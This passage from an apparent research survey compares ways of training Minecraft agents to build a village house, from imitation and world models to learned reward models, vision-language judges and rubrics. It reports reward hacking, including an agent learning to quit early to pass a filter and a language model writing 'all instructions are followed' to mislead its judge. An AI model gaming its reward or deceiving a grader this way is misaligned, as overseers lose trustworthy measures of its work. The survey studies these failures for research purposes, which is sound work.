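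|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 30.0% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| GROW | 59.6% | 68.4% | 49.0% |

VPT's low scores are unsurprising, since it can't follow instructions. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because the agents differ in size and training data. It also has no column for building. The program that rewards GROW checks for inventory changes and defeated enemies, neither of which would show whether a house was any good.

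*HISTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between three networks. The first chooses the next subtask, the second carries it out with the keyboard and mouse, and the third estimates whether it is finished. The second network learns facts about Minecraft, then learns by imitating recordings, and finally learns from rewards based on progress recorded by the game. HiSTEVE scored 85.0% on MineStudio Bench, a set of short tasks, 20 points above the strongest rival. It scored 37.4% on the OpenHA benchmark, only 0.6 points above the strongest rival.

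The third network addresses a fault in many BASALT agents, which stopped too early or never stopped. The full system reached its goals more than twice as often as one that used the same acting network but moved on after a fixed time. However, every subtask needs a completion condition that is visible on the screen. "Craft an iron pickaxe", Tang and colleagues' main example of a long task, has an obvious one. None of HiSTEVE's headline results involves a building. A designer could perhaps write a completion condition for a finished wall, but matching the village's style would still be hard to specify.

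### Dreamer 4: practising in an imagined game

Rewards normally require practice in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, found a way round this with an agent called Dreamer 4, which learned only from 2,541 hours of VPT's contractor recordings. It contains a *world model*, a network that predicts the next images from the previous ones and the agent's actions. Training has three stages:

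1. The world model learns from the recordings how the game responds to actions.
2. Hafner and colleagues add a policy, which clones the players' actions, and a reward model, which predicts when a player completes one of 20 tasks.
3. The policy plays inside the world model, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more from the reward model. A penalty keeps it close to the cloned version.

Each agent played 1,000 hour-long games. VPT without reward training got no further than making sticks, which it did in 53% of them. A cloned policy based on Gemma 3, a Google model for language and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 made one in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games.

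Part of this improvement came before any reward training. Cloning worked better when the policy started from the world model than from Gemma 3, so learning to predict video seems to help an agent act. Practice inside the world model then improved results further, especially for the items that were hardest to get.

Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 beat VPT with a hundredth of the data. They count 270,000 hours of video for VPT, the total before filtering. Baker and colleagues trained VPT on about 70,000 hours, roughly 28 times as many as Dreamer 4 used.

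The reward model was trained to predict events logged by the recording software, so it still depends on code that someone wrote to detect each event. The log has no event for a house that suits its village, so training an agent to build one this way would require another source of labels, such as people's judgements of recorded houses.

Hafner and colleagues tested whether their world model could simulate construction by having a person play inside it and try to build a three-by-three wall. The person completed 14 of 16 such tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier world model they tried, where large structures that nobody had built soon appeared on the screen. The test did not measure the agent's ability to build. Their world model keeps only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so a wall could change while an agent was working on the other side of the house.

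### Mirror: imagine the next second, then find the keys

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, removed both the rewards and the recorded actions. Their system, Mirror, has two networks. A *video planner* takes the images so far and generates a short video of what a skilled player would see next. A *video-to-action model* then works out which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. In symbols,

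$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_{\text{planner}}(\cdot \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{action}}(\cdot \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, \hat{o}_{t+1}),$$

where $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the imagined next image. The second network is an inverse dynamics model, like the one in VPT. VPT used it to label old videos, whereas Mirror uses it to act.

Mirror learns the task in its planner. Ryu and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter NVIDIA video model and trained it on about 2,900 hours of the VPT contractors' videos, without the actions. They then trained a version for each BASALT task on the organisers' videos of people doing that task. The planner generates 1.6 seconds of video at a time.

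The video-to-action model has no recordings to learn from, so it learns by playing. Suppose there is a gap in a wall:

1. The planner generates a video in which a block fills the gap.
2. The video-to-action model is still untrained and chooses the space bar instead of the right mouse button.
3. The agent jumps, and the view on the screen rises.
4. The model trains on what really happened, and learns that the space bar goes with a rising view.

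A failed attempt still produces a correct training example, because the model pairs the agent's action with the images that followed it rather than with the plan. The planner then makes a new plan from wherever the agent ended up.

The agent can't learn to place a block this way unless it clicks the right button at least once, so Ryu and colleagues add random variation to its actions. The planner keeps generating videos in which a block fills the gap until a random click places one. The model can then learn from that click, and the agent can move on to the next part of the wall. The random variation changes slowly, so a key tends to stay down for several steps, which matters for actions such as chopping a tree, where the agent has to hold the button down.

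Ryu and colleagues argue that errors don't build up in Mirror, because each plan starts from the real images. This depends on the planner being able to continue from situations that skilled players rarely got into. In longer tasks it often couldn't, which they list among the system's limitations.

Pressing Escape isn't visible in a video, so the planner couldn't learn from the images when players ended the episode. Ryu and colleagues trained it to generate a grey screen at those moments. In the waterfall task, they treated a grey screen in the plan as an Escape press, so the planner had to learn when to stop without the video-to-action model having to learn which key to press.

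### Did Mirror build a house?

After only five hours of practice in game time, Mirror outperformed the other learned agents. Ryu and colleagues tested it in the 11 worlds from the 2022 competition. For the competition entries, they used videos the organisers had released.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, trained on players' actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
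| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT with further cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEVE-1 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHA | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp (scripted building) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

So Ryu and colleagues did include the house task, and Mirror never succeeded at it. The same goes for the three instruction-following models.

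They say in their abstract that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks. That is true of caves, but GoUp, which uses hand-written scripts, matched Mirror on waterfalls and beat it on the other two tasks. Averaged over all four, GoUp succeeded in 45% of attempts and Mirror in about 30%. Mirror did have one clear advantage, which was that it swam out from under the water it had poured. GoUp's agent sometimes froze there because nobody had written a script for being underwater.

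Ryu and colleagues also believe that Mirror is the first agent to make a successful waterfall from learned behaviour alone. They may have overlooked obsidian's 2021 agent, which also learned to make waterfalls but isn't in their comparison.

The differences between the learned agents are uncertain. Their percentages match whole numbers of successes in 11 attempts, so Mirror found nine caves and UniTeam seven. Even an agent that failed all 11 attempts could have a true success rate of up to about 24%. But all eight learned agents in the table scored zero on the house, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

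Missing action labels can't fully explain why Mirror failed, since the version trained on players' actions failed too. A likely cause is the planner, which both versions share. It was trained on 32-second clips, and Ryu and colleagues ran it for up to about five minutes, but people take six and a half minutes on average to build the house. It also stores only the last 12 seconds of images, so its memory could easily be missing walls it had already finished.

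The video-to-action model may also have contributed. In a separate test, Ryu and colleagues gave the planner short text prompts. When asked to place blocks, the self-taught version succeeded in three of ten attempts, compared with seven for the version trained on players' actions. Nobody has tested which of these problems matters most for the house.

Mirror did better at making tools. After 140 hours of practice, it crafted an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of hour-long games, again without rewards or recorded actions. The version trained on players' actions obtained diamonds in 5.5% of games, nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4. For these longer tasks, though, Ryu and colleagues wrote a program that read the agent's inventory and set the next item as the planner's goal. Such a program would be little help in building a house, because the inventory doesn't show whether the roof is finished.

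### What a pass mark leaves out

The 2022 judges compared pairs of videos, but Ryu and colleagues scored each attempt as a success or a failure. An agent passes the cave task if it enters a cave or ravine. It passes the waterfall task if it empties its water bucket and has the waterfall in view when the episode ends. Ryu and colleagues don't say what counts as a success for the pen or the house.

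Unlike TrueSkill scores, success rates based on a pass mark show whether two agents both finished their houses or both failed. They also don't depend on which other agents take part, so researchers can compare agents from different years.

The drawback is that the score no longer measures quality. BASALT requires a *beautiful* waterfall and a *scenic* picture, but an agent could pass Ryu and colleagues' test by emptying its bucket on flat ground and standing there looking at the puddle. In 2022, judges penalised GoUp's waterfalls for poor locations and poor pictures, neither of which this test would penalise.

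Success rate can leave out much of what the house scores measure. GoUp's success rate at building houses is 91%, against 100% for people, but its house score on the 2022 leaderboard was only 56% of the way from the cloned baseline to the average of the two people. The measures can differ this much because an agent can nearly always finish a house and still lose nearly every comparison with a person's house. For caves, where there is less room for taste, both measures rank UniTeam first, GoUp second and the baseline third.

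A pass/fail criterion is also easier to exploit. Mirror never trained on the waterfall criterion, so its waterfalls are fair evidence that it learned something from the videos. If a later team tuned an agent to raise this success rate, the agent would gain nothing by looking for a good spot and could save time by pouring the water immediately.

### Builders that write code

Another group of agents skips gameplay recordings. A language model designs the building, and ordinary software places the blocks. Chen and Gao (2025), in *APT*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles text and images, in roughly this way:

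1. The model receives a description or a picture and writes out the parts of the building, their sizes and the order of construction.
2. It writes Python code that produces a list of blocks, each with a type and three coordinates.
3. Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters with code, moves the character and places each block.
4. If something goes wrong, the model can examine screenshots and revise the plan.

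APT scored 97.8% when building a simple wooden house from a detailed written description, but only 47.5% when copying a village house from a picture. It used the right materials for the village house but failed to reproduce its shape. BASALT's judges had to make a similar distinction between using the right blocks and matching the style.

These scores aren't comparable with BASALT's because GPT-4o did both the designing and the marking, and none of the five task descriptions includes an existing village that the agent has to match or leave unharmed.

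The agents also have very different access to the game:

| | BASALT | Mineflayer |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | The image on the screen | Data about its position, health, inventory and surroundings |
| How it places a block | It selects the item, aims with the mouse and clicks | A program calls a ready-made function |
| How it gets somewhere | It presses keys and steers round obstacles | A program gives coordinates and software finds a path |
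| How it checks the far wall | It walks round and looks | A program can look up nearby blocks |

BASALT's rules forbid most of what the right-hand column lists. An agent with this access wouldn't need to aim precisely or remember what the back wall looked like. It would also have the task description, including the rule against harming the village, but it would still have to decide what makes a house fit in with its neighbours.

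Researchers have since built larger tests for this approach. *MineAnyBuild* (2025) has 4,000 tasks in which a model must turn instructions into a building plan that software can carry out. In *MineCEraft* (2026), a language model plans a construction and then writes commands for Mineflayer, and it can use a library of ready-made skills. The system logs every block the agent places or removes, which would make it easy to spot an agent taking apart a neighbour's wall.

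Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report the most striking recent result with Mineflayer in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. They put four agents based on Google's newest model into a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and succeeded after a little over 27 hours. They received only a paragraph stating the goal and general instructions for working carefully, with no demonstrations, reward or advice on strategy.

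Along the way the agents built shelters, a bridge across a lava lake and a staircase up a cliff. These structures only had to work, and the agents could tell from the game whether they did. The server log recorded when the dragon died, so Faldor and colleagues didn't need judges to decide whether the team had won.

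## Do demonstrations remove the specification problem or move it?

Demonstrations mostly move the specification problem. A designer who trains an agent on recordings has to choose the recordings instead of defining a good house in code, and the agent can learn the wrong rule from them. A wrong rule learned this way is usually less dangerous than a flawed written reward, because an agent that only copies people isn't searching for loopholes. That protection weakens when the designer adds a learned score to make the agent better than the people it copies.

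### The case for imitation

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who build a house in a village follow many rules that the task description leaves out, such as keeping a neighbour's front door clear. Their recordings reflect those rules.
2. An agent that copies recordings has no score to maximise, so it can't profit from a mistake in the score.
3. An imitating agent should therefore avoid both side effects and specification gaming.

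The crafting-table loophole gives this some support, because the VPT agent that had imitated the opening minutes of human games avoided it.

The argument works best when the agent faces situations much like those in the recordings. The agent then doesn't need to have learned why players left the farms alone, as long as it does the same.

### Why did nobody build on the wheat field?

Suppose no recorded player builds on a farm, and the agent then starts in a village where the only flat ground is a wheat field. Several rules fit the recordings, but they lead to different houses:

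| Rule that fits the recordings | What an agent following it does in the new village |
|---|---|
| Don't damage crops | Levels part of a hillside and builds there |
| Build on flat ground | Builds on the wheat |
| Build beside the path | Builds on the wheat if the path runs past it |

If the recorded players always had a flat, empty site beside the path, their actions can't show which of these rules they were following. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, since many reward functions can explain the same recordings. A cloned agent doesn't store an explicit rule, but it still has to act in the new village, and its training didn't specifically teach it to protect the wheat.

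A large dataset can contain very little evidence about a constraint. Suppose players ran short of blocks near a neighbour's wall in only 20 of the 778 house episodes, and never took any from it. At the 95% confidence level, those 20 cases are consistent with up to 14% of players being willing to do so. The other 758 episodes add no evidence, because those players had no reason to touch the wall.

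*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines a simple case of this ambiguity. It repeats an experiment in which Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a series of mazes, where going for the colour and going for the shape both earned full reward. They then put the agent in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It generally went for the gem, so it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

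In the repeat experiment, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training) could switch the agent's preference from colour to shape. The designer's reward and the type of maze were the same each time.

These agents learned from rewards, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about imitation. But the ambiguity came from the training mazes, where every goal was both yellow and a line, so recordings of a person walking to those goals would be just as ambiguous.

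*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another version, in which researchers move the goal after training and the agent still goes to the goal's old location. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, even though the feedback in training was correct.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a loss of ability. In one of its tasks, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by closely following an expert's path. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This doesn't count as goal misgeneralisation because the agent wasn't competently pursuing any goal.

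The distinction matters for BASALT because nobody can see where an agent would put a house until it can build one. In the latest test, every agent that learned to build from data scored zero on the house task, which is little evidence of whether they learned to protect crops.

A designer can reduce the ambiguity by recording people in more varied villages. If some players level a hillside when a flat wheat field lies next to it, the rule "build on flat ground" no longer fits the recordings. This helps even if the designer hasn't thought of every constraint beforehand, because varied villages will separate some rules by luck. But to be sure of separating two particular rules, the designer has to know which two to look for.

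### Choosing recordings can amount to writing a reward

BEDD's success label only means that the player ended the episode by hand, which limits how much filtering for successes can improve the dataset. By this definition, Milani and colleagues count 95% of all recordings as successes, from 92% for houses to 98% for waterfalls.

Filtering by this label would remove about 62 of the 778 house episodes. It would keep a house that blocks a neighbour's door as long as the player pressed Escape, but remove a beautiful house if time ran out during the tour.

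Milani and colleagues warn that MineRL can start the animal pen task in a snowy village, where there are no animals. The organisers kept such villages out of the test worlds. A contractor who started in one couldn't have built a valid pen, but could still have recorded a "success" by pressing Escape.

The filter is closely related to a reward function. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the designer keeps recording $\tau_i$ and 0 otherwise. Behavioural cloning then minimises

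$$-\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $\log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm makes the same kind of update on the agent's own episodes, with each episode's return in place of $w_i$. Filtering by BEDD's label therefore resembles giving 1 point for ending the episode by hand and 0 for anything else.

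This crude reward does little harm when it filters a fixed set of human recordings, because the agent can only copy what people did, and those people were trying to build houses. It becomes dangerous if the designer also uses it to filter the agent's own attempts, retrains the agent on those that pass, and repeats the process.

Suppose the agent quits within the first second in 1% of its attempts and runs out of time in half of the others. The filter removes the attempts that run out of time but keeps the ones where the agent quits, so quitting makes up about 2% of the next training set. If the next agent quits at that rate and still runs out of time in half of its other attempts because it can't reliably tell when a house is finished, the filter roughly doubles the share of quitting again. If this continues, quitting accounts for more than half of all attempts after seven rounds. The agent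 has then learned to pass the filter without building a house, even though nobody wrote a reward function.

Even routine data cleaning can change the task. Milani and colleagues' code removes the steps in which the player did nothing, because doing so had helped VPT. But the house task requires a slow tour, and some players may turn a little, pause, and turn again. Removing those pauses means the agent learns from a faster tour than the judges would have liked.

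### Copying the teachers' faults

If 5% of players trample a farm on their way to the building site, an agent that imitates them perfectly will do so in 5% of episodes. Behavioural cloning trains it to copy careful and careless players alike. A designer could remove the careless recordings, but would first have to decide what counts as careless.

An agent can sometimes do better than the people it imitates. If each player misplaces a different roof block, an agent that follows the majority at every step could avoid all their mistakes. This needs many recordings of nearly the same situation, which are scarce in Minecraft. Always choosing the most common action can also leave the agent doing nothing, as in the earlier example of right clicks. The loss measures agreement with the players, so any improvement on them is a by-product.

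Zhang and colleagues make a similar complaint about language agents, that ordinary imitation assumes the demonstrations are close to the best possible behaviour, and good demonstrations are expensive to collect. On three benchmarks where a program could check the outcome, they first trained agents by imitation, and reinforcement learning then improved them further. Reinforcement learning from the original pretrained model, without imitation first, gave the worst results on all three benchmarks and made training unstable.

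The village house task has no such reward. To get an agent to build better houses than the contractors did, a designer needs another way to tell it which houses are better.

### NotYourRL: an accurate score that didn't help

One option is a *learned reward model*, a network trained on judgements or demonstrations to output a score. To train it on comparisons, the designer shows people two clips and records which one they prefer. The network scores each clip, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices likely under Jeon and colleagues' formula, with the two clips as the options. The agent then practises with the network's score as its reward.

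NotYourRL, the team that came third in BASALT in 2021, tried a version of this. According to Shah and colleagues, the team followed a 2018 method by Borja Ibarz and colleagues that combined demonstrations with human preferences to train agents on Atari games. NotYourRL first trained its agent by imitation. It then repeatedly collected comparisons, updated the reward model, trained the agent on the new scores, and let it play to produce more clips.

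The team ran short of time and replaced the human judges with three automatic rules:

| Clips in the comparison | Automatic winner |
|---|---|
| A person and the agent | The person |
| The agent and a random policy | The agent |
| An earlier and a later part of an episode | The later part |

The reward model predicted the winner more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But training on its scores didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the version that had learned by imitation alone.

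The rules help explain how both results could be true. They rank a clip of a person walking across an empty field above one of the agent placing a good wall, and a clip of a player looking around at the end above one of the same player laying the floor. A network could predict many of these rankings by learning what human mouse movements look like, without learning anything about houses.

Suppose 60% of the comparisons involve a person and the agent. A model that recognises the person every time and guesses on the rest will be right 80% of the time. Shah and colleagues likewise suspect that the clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. They expect real human judgements would have worked better.

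### KAIROS: imitation and preferences together

The KAIROS team did use human judgements in 2022. Its method, Preference-Based IQ-Learning, extends IQ-Learn, which recovers both a policy and a reward from the same Q-values. Milani and colleagues describe how the parts fit together:

1. The agent, which uses the VPT network, plays the task and records videos.
2. People compare pairs of these videos, and a reward model attached to VPT learns to predict their choices.
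3. The agent's Q-values train on two objectives at once. The IQ-Learn part favours what the demonstrators did, and the reinforcement learning part favours whatever earns a high score from the reward model.
4. Two penalties discourage the agent from departing from the recorded actions and from changing its policy too much in one round.

At the half-built wall, 60% of players placed a block and 40% turned. Imitation alone can only reproduce that split. If people consistently prefer videos with finished walls, the reward model can give placing a block a higher reward than turning, and the agent could in principle build more reliably than the players.

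KAIROS averaged −0.36, against −0.32 for the cloning baseline. It scored slightly higher than the baseline on caves (−0.35 against −0.43) and houses (−0.36 against −0.42), but lower on waterfalls (−0.32 against −0.23) and animal pens (−0.41 against −0.19). There were too many draws, and too few comparisons between any two agents, to conclude that preferences helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

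The competition also gave the method little human feedback and computing time. The organisers retrained the finalists' agents with at most ten hours of feedback and four days of computing, shared between all four tasks. Two and a half hours of feedback per task would allow about 30 comparisons of whole episodes, if each took five minutes, as it did for judges in the final evaluation. Short clips would allow more comparisons, but a house would be harder to judge from a few seconds of video.

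### Searching for the judge's mistakes

KAIROS and NotYourRL had trouble getting any benefit from a learned reward. A different problem, reward hacking, appears when an agent becomes good at earning one. Ibarz and colleagues had already encountered it in their Atari experiments, and in 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when training optimises hard against a learned reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) summarises the lesson that optimising hard enough against a fixed, imperfect reward model ends in reward hacking, just as it does with a written reward.

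A made-up example shows why a model can look reliable in testing and still fail in this way. Suppose a reward model ranks 999 out of every 1,000 attempts at a house correctly. The remaining attempt is a pile of blocks that happens to look like a splendid house from one angle, and the model gives it the highest score of all. A designer who generates some attempts and keeps the best-scoring one will get a pile of blocks with these probabilities:

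| Attempts to choose from | Chance that the winner is a pile of blocks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The model's average accuracy is the same in every row. Reinforcement learning can be worse than picking from a list, because the agent can learn to produce more of whatever scored well. People can label the new failures and retrain the model, as the methods of Ibarz and KAIROS allow, but they have to repeat this as long as the agent keeps changing.

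### Can a vision-language model judge the work?

Human comparisons are expensive, so researchers have tried using *vision-language models*, which take images and text as input, as automatic judges. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to score videos of robots from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion).

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so they are poor material for teaching a judge to recognize failure. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from the successful ones. They paired some videos with a different instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot was labeled as a failure to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot finished the task.

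Cutting videos short relies on an assumption similar to NotYourRL's rule that later clips are better. But Lee and colleagues used another model to check each example against written criteria and threw out those whose score didn't fit.

Removing the artificial failures from the training data raised the smaller judge's average error from 0.845 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale, even though the data still included real failures from one type of robot. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model doesn't learn what to avoid from recordings of success alone, although the model was a judge rather than an imitating agent.

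The larger judge had an average error of 0.665, the lowest of the 22 models in the comparison. Lee and colleagues then used it as the reward for training a real robot arm on two tasks:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward's larger model | 50% | 80% |
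| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so the smaller differences are uncertain. But the learned judge clearly helped, and people still gave better rewards than it did.

In separate simulations, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models also produced better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. NotYourRL's experience doesn't contradict this, because Lee and colleagues measured accuracy against the simulator's record of real progress, while NotYourRL used rules that could be wrong about which clip was better.

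The result may not hold for the village house. The robot episodes lasted at most 70 steps, while an average house takes about 7,800. The robot tasks also leave little room for taste, since a drawer is either open or not. Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work.

### The same video, described differently

A model judge needs a description of the task, so the designer again writes a specification, this time in English. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording matters in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*. They took 2,390 robot videos with known progress scores and wrote about nine versions of each instruction, filtering out any that changed its meaning.

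In one example, a judge scored the same robot video 1 out of 5 when the instruction was "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 when it was "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

The table gives the share of videos that received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) under different wordings. In one test, the researchers replaced words with synonyms. In the other, they turned a description of an action into a description of the desired result, or the reverse.

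| Judge | Synonyms | Action and result exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward, larger | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| RoboReward, smaller | 3.4% | 8.6% |

The judges look worse in these figures than they would if tested with a single rewording, because one odd answer among nine counts against them. When the researchers swapped action and result, an individual rewording changed GPT-5.1's verdict 10.1% of the time. The RoboReward models may also have had an advantage, since Jeung and colleagues took the videos from RoboReward's test set, which resembles the data those models trained on.

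When Jeung and colleagues used the judges to pick the best of several attempts, the more consistent judges chose better attempts, even when the judges' average errors were similar. Neither larger general-purpose models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more consistent.

A designer might ask for a village house "in the style of the village" or one that "fits in with its neighbours". BASALT's human judges would probably treat these as the same request. A designer who used a model as the judge would have to test whether the model did too.

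### Language models trained on expert answers

Training language models presents a similar difficulty when a program can't check the answers, as with a request for a poem. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used only questions and expert answers to train language models to reason. Their method, RARO, resembles GAIL. One language model acts as both the writer, which answers a question, and the critic, which compares that answer with the expert's.

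The critic earns a point for identifying the expert's answer, and the writer earns a point if the critic picks the writer's answer instead. If the critic declares a tie, both can earn part of a point. Cai and colleagues first tried a critic that judged one answer at a time. As the writer improved, that critic could only guess, and training became unstable. They fixed this by showing the critic both answers and allowing ties.

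RARO beat the other methods without an answer checker by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 points on general mathematics. On poetry, its win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher than that of the other methods. GPT-5 judged the poems, so the poetry result depends on that model's ratings.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three ways of training on questions that do have checkable answers. This makes it possible to measure how much a reward inferred from demonstrations loses against the real one. These are the scores for two of its models:

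| Test and model | Imitation | Reward inferred from demonstrations | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| School mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| Mixed academic subjects, Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| Mixed academic subjects, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| Medical reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
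| Medical reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |

(The inferred reward comes in several versions. The table uses the one with the sparsest rewards.)

In school mathematics, the inferred reward provided most of the benefit of knowing the correct answers. Elsewhere it helped little, and Llama did slightly worse with it than with plain imitation. Demonstrations can therefore support a useful reward, but a designer without an answer key would have trouble telling which of these cases their task resembled.

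### Writing a checklist instead

Another approach is to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a model judge checks one by one. If criterion $k$ has a positive weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A rubric for the village house might include a door, windows, a roof of the right material and a site beside the path. The designer no longer has to write code that recognises a window, but still has to think of everything that belongs in the rubric.

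In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in this way on medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the judges' decisions against a panel of three leading models that was not used in training.

With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

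Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. Often a criterion required two things and they accepted an answer with only one. In other cases they gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied, or for a passage on roughly the right subject.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. In medicine, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

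Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics contained. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should include, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Weighting these changes gives roughly 13 points out of 100 added to the reward by the first and about 0.2 removed by the second. The model could therefore make more mistakes and still earn a higher reward, as long as it covered more topics.

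This evidence is limited because the panel consists of models, which may share blind spots with the judges, and because the link between the rubrics' contents and the worse answers is only a correlation. Still, a designer could easily repeat the imbalance in Minecraft. Listing the parts of a house takes a few minutes, but "without harming the village" covers an open-ended set of things to avoid. Recordings were supposed to supply that part of the task.

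Some exploits are easier to fix once someone has noticed them. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that a model in training began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. The researchers added two criteria requiring the judge to check for such tricks, and say this solved the problem in their experiments.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the rubric was removed. The gap shrank as the model learned and stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Under the weak judge, the training reward was still rising at that point, so a designer who watched only the reward would have kept training the model.

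*Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to earn a high score with one fixed template. This can make an existing rubric harder to exploit, but someone still has to notice that the rubric has no criterion about the neighbour's front door.
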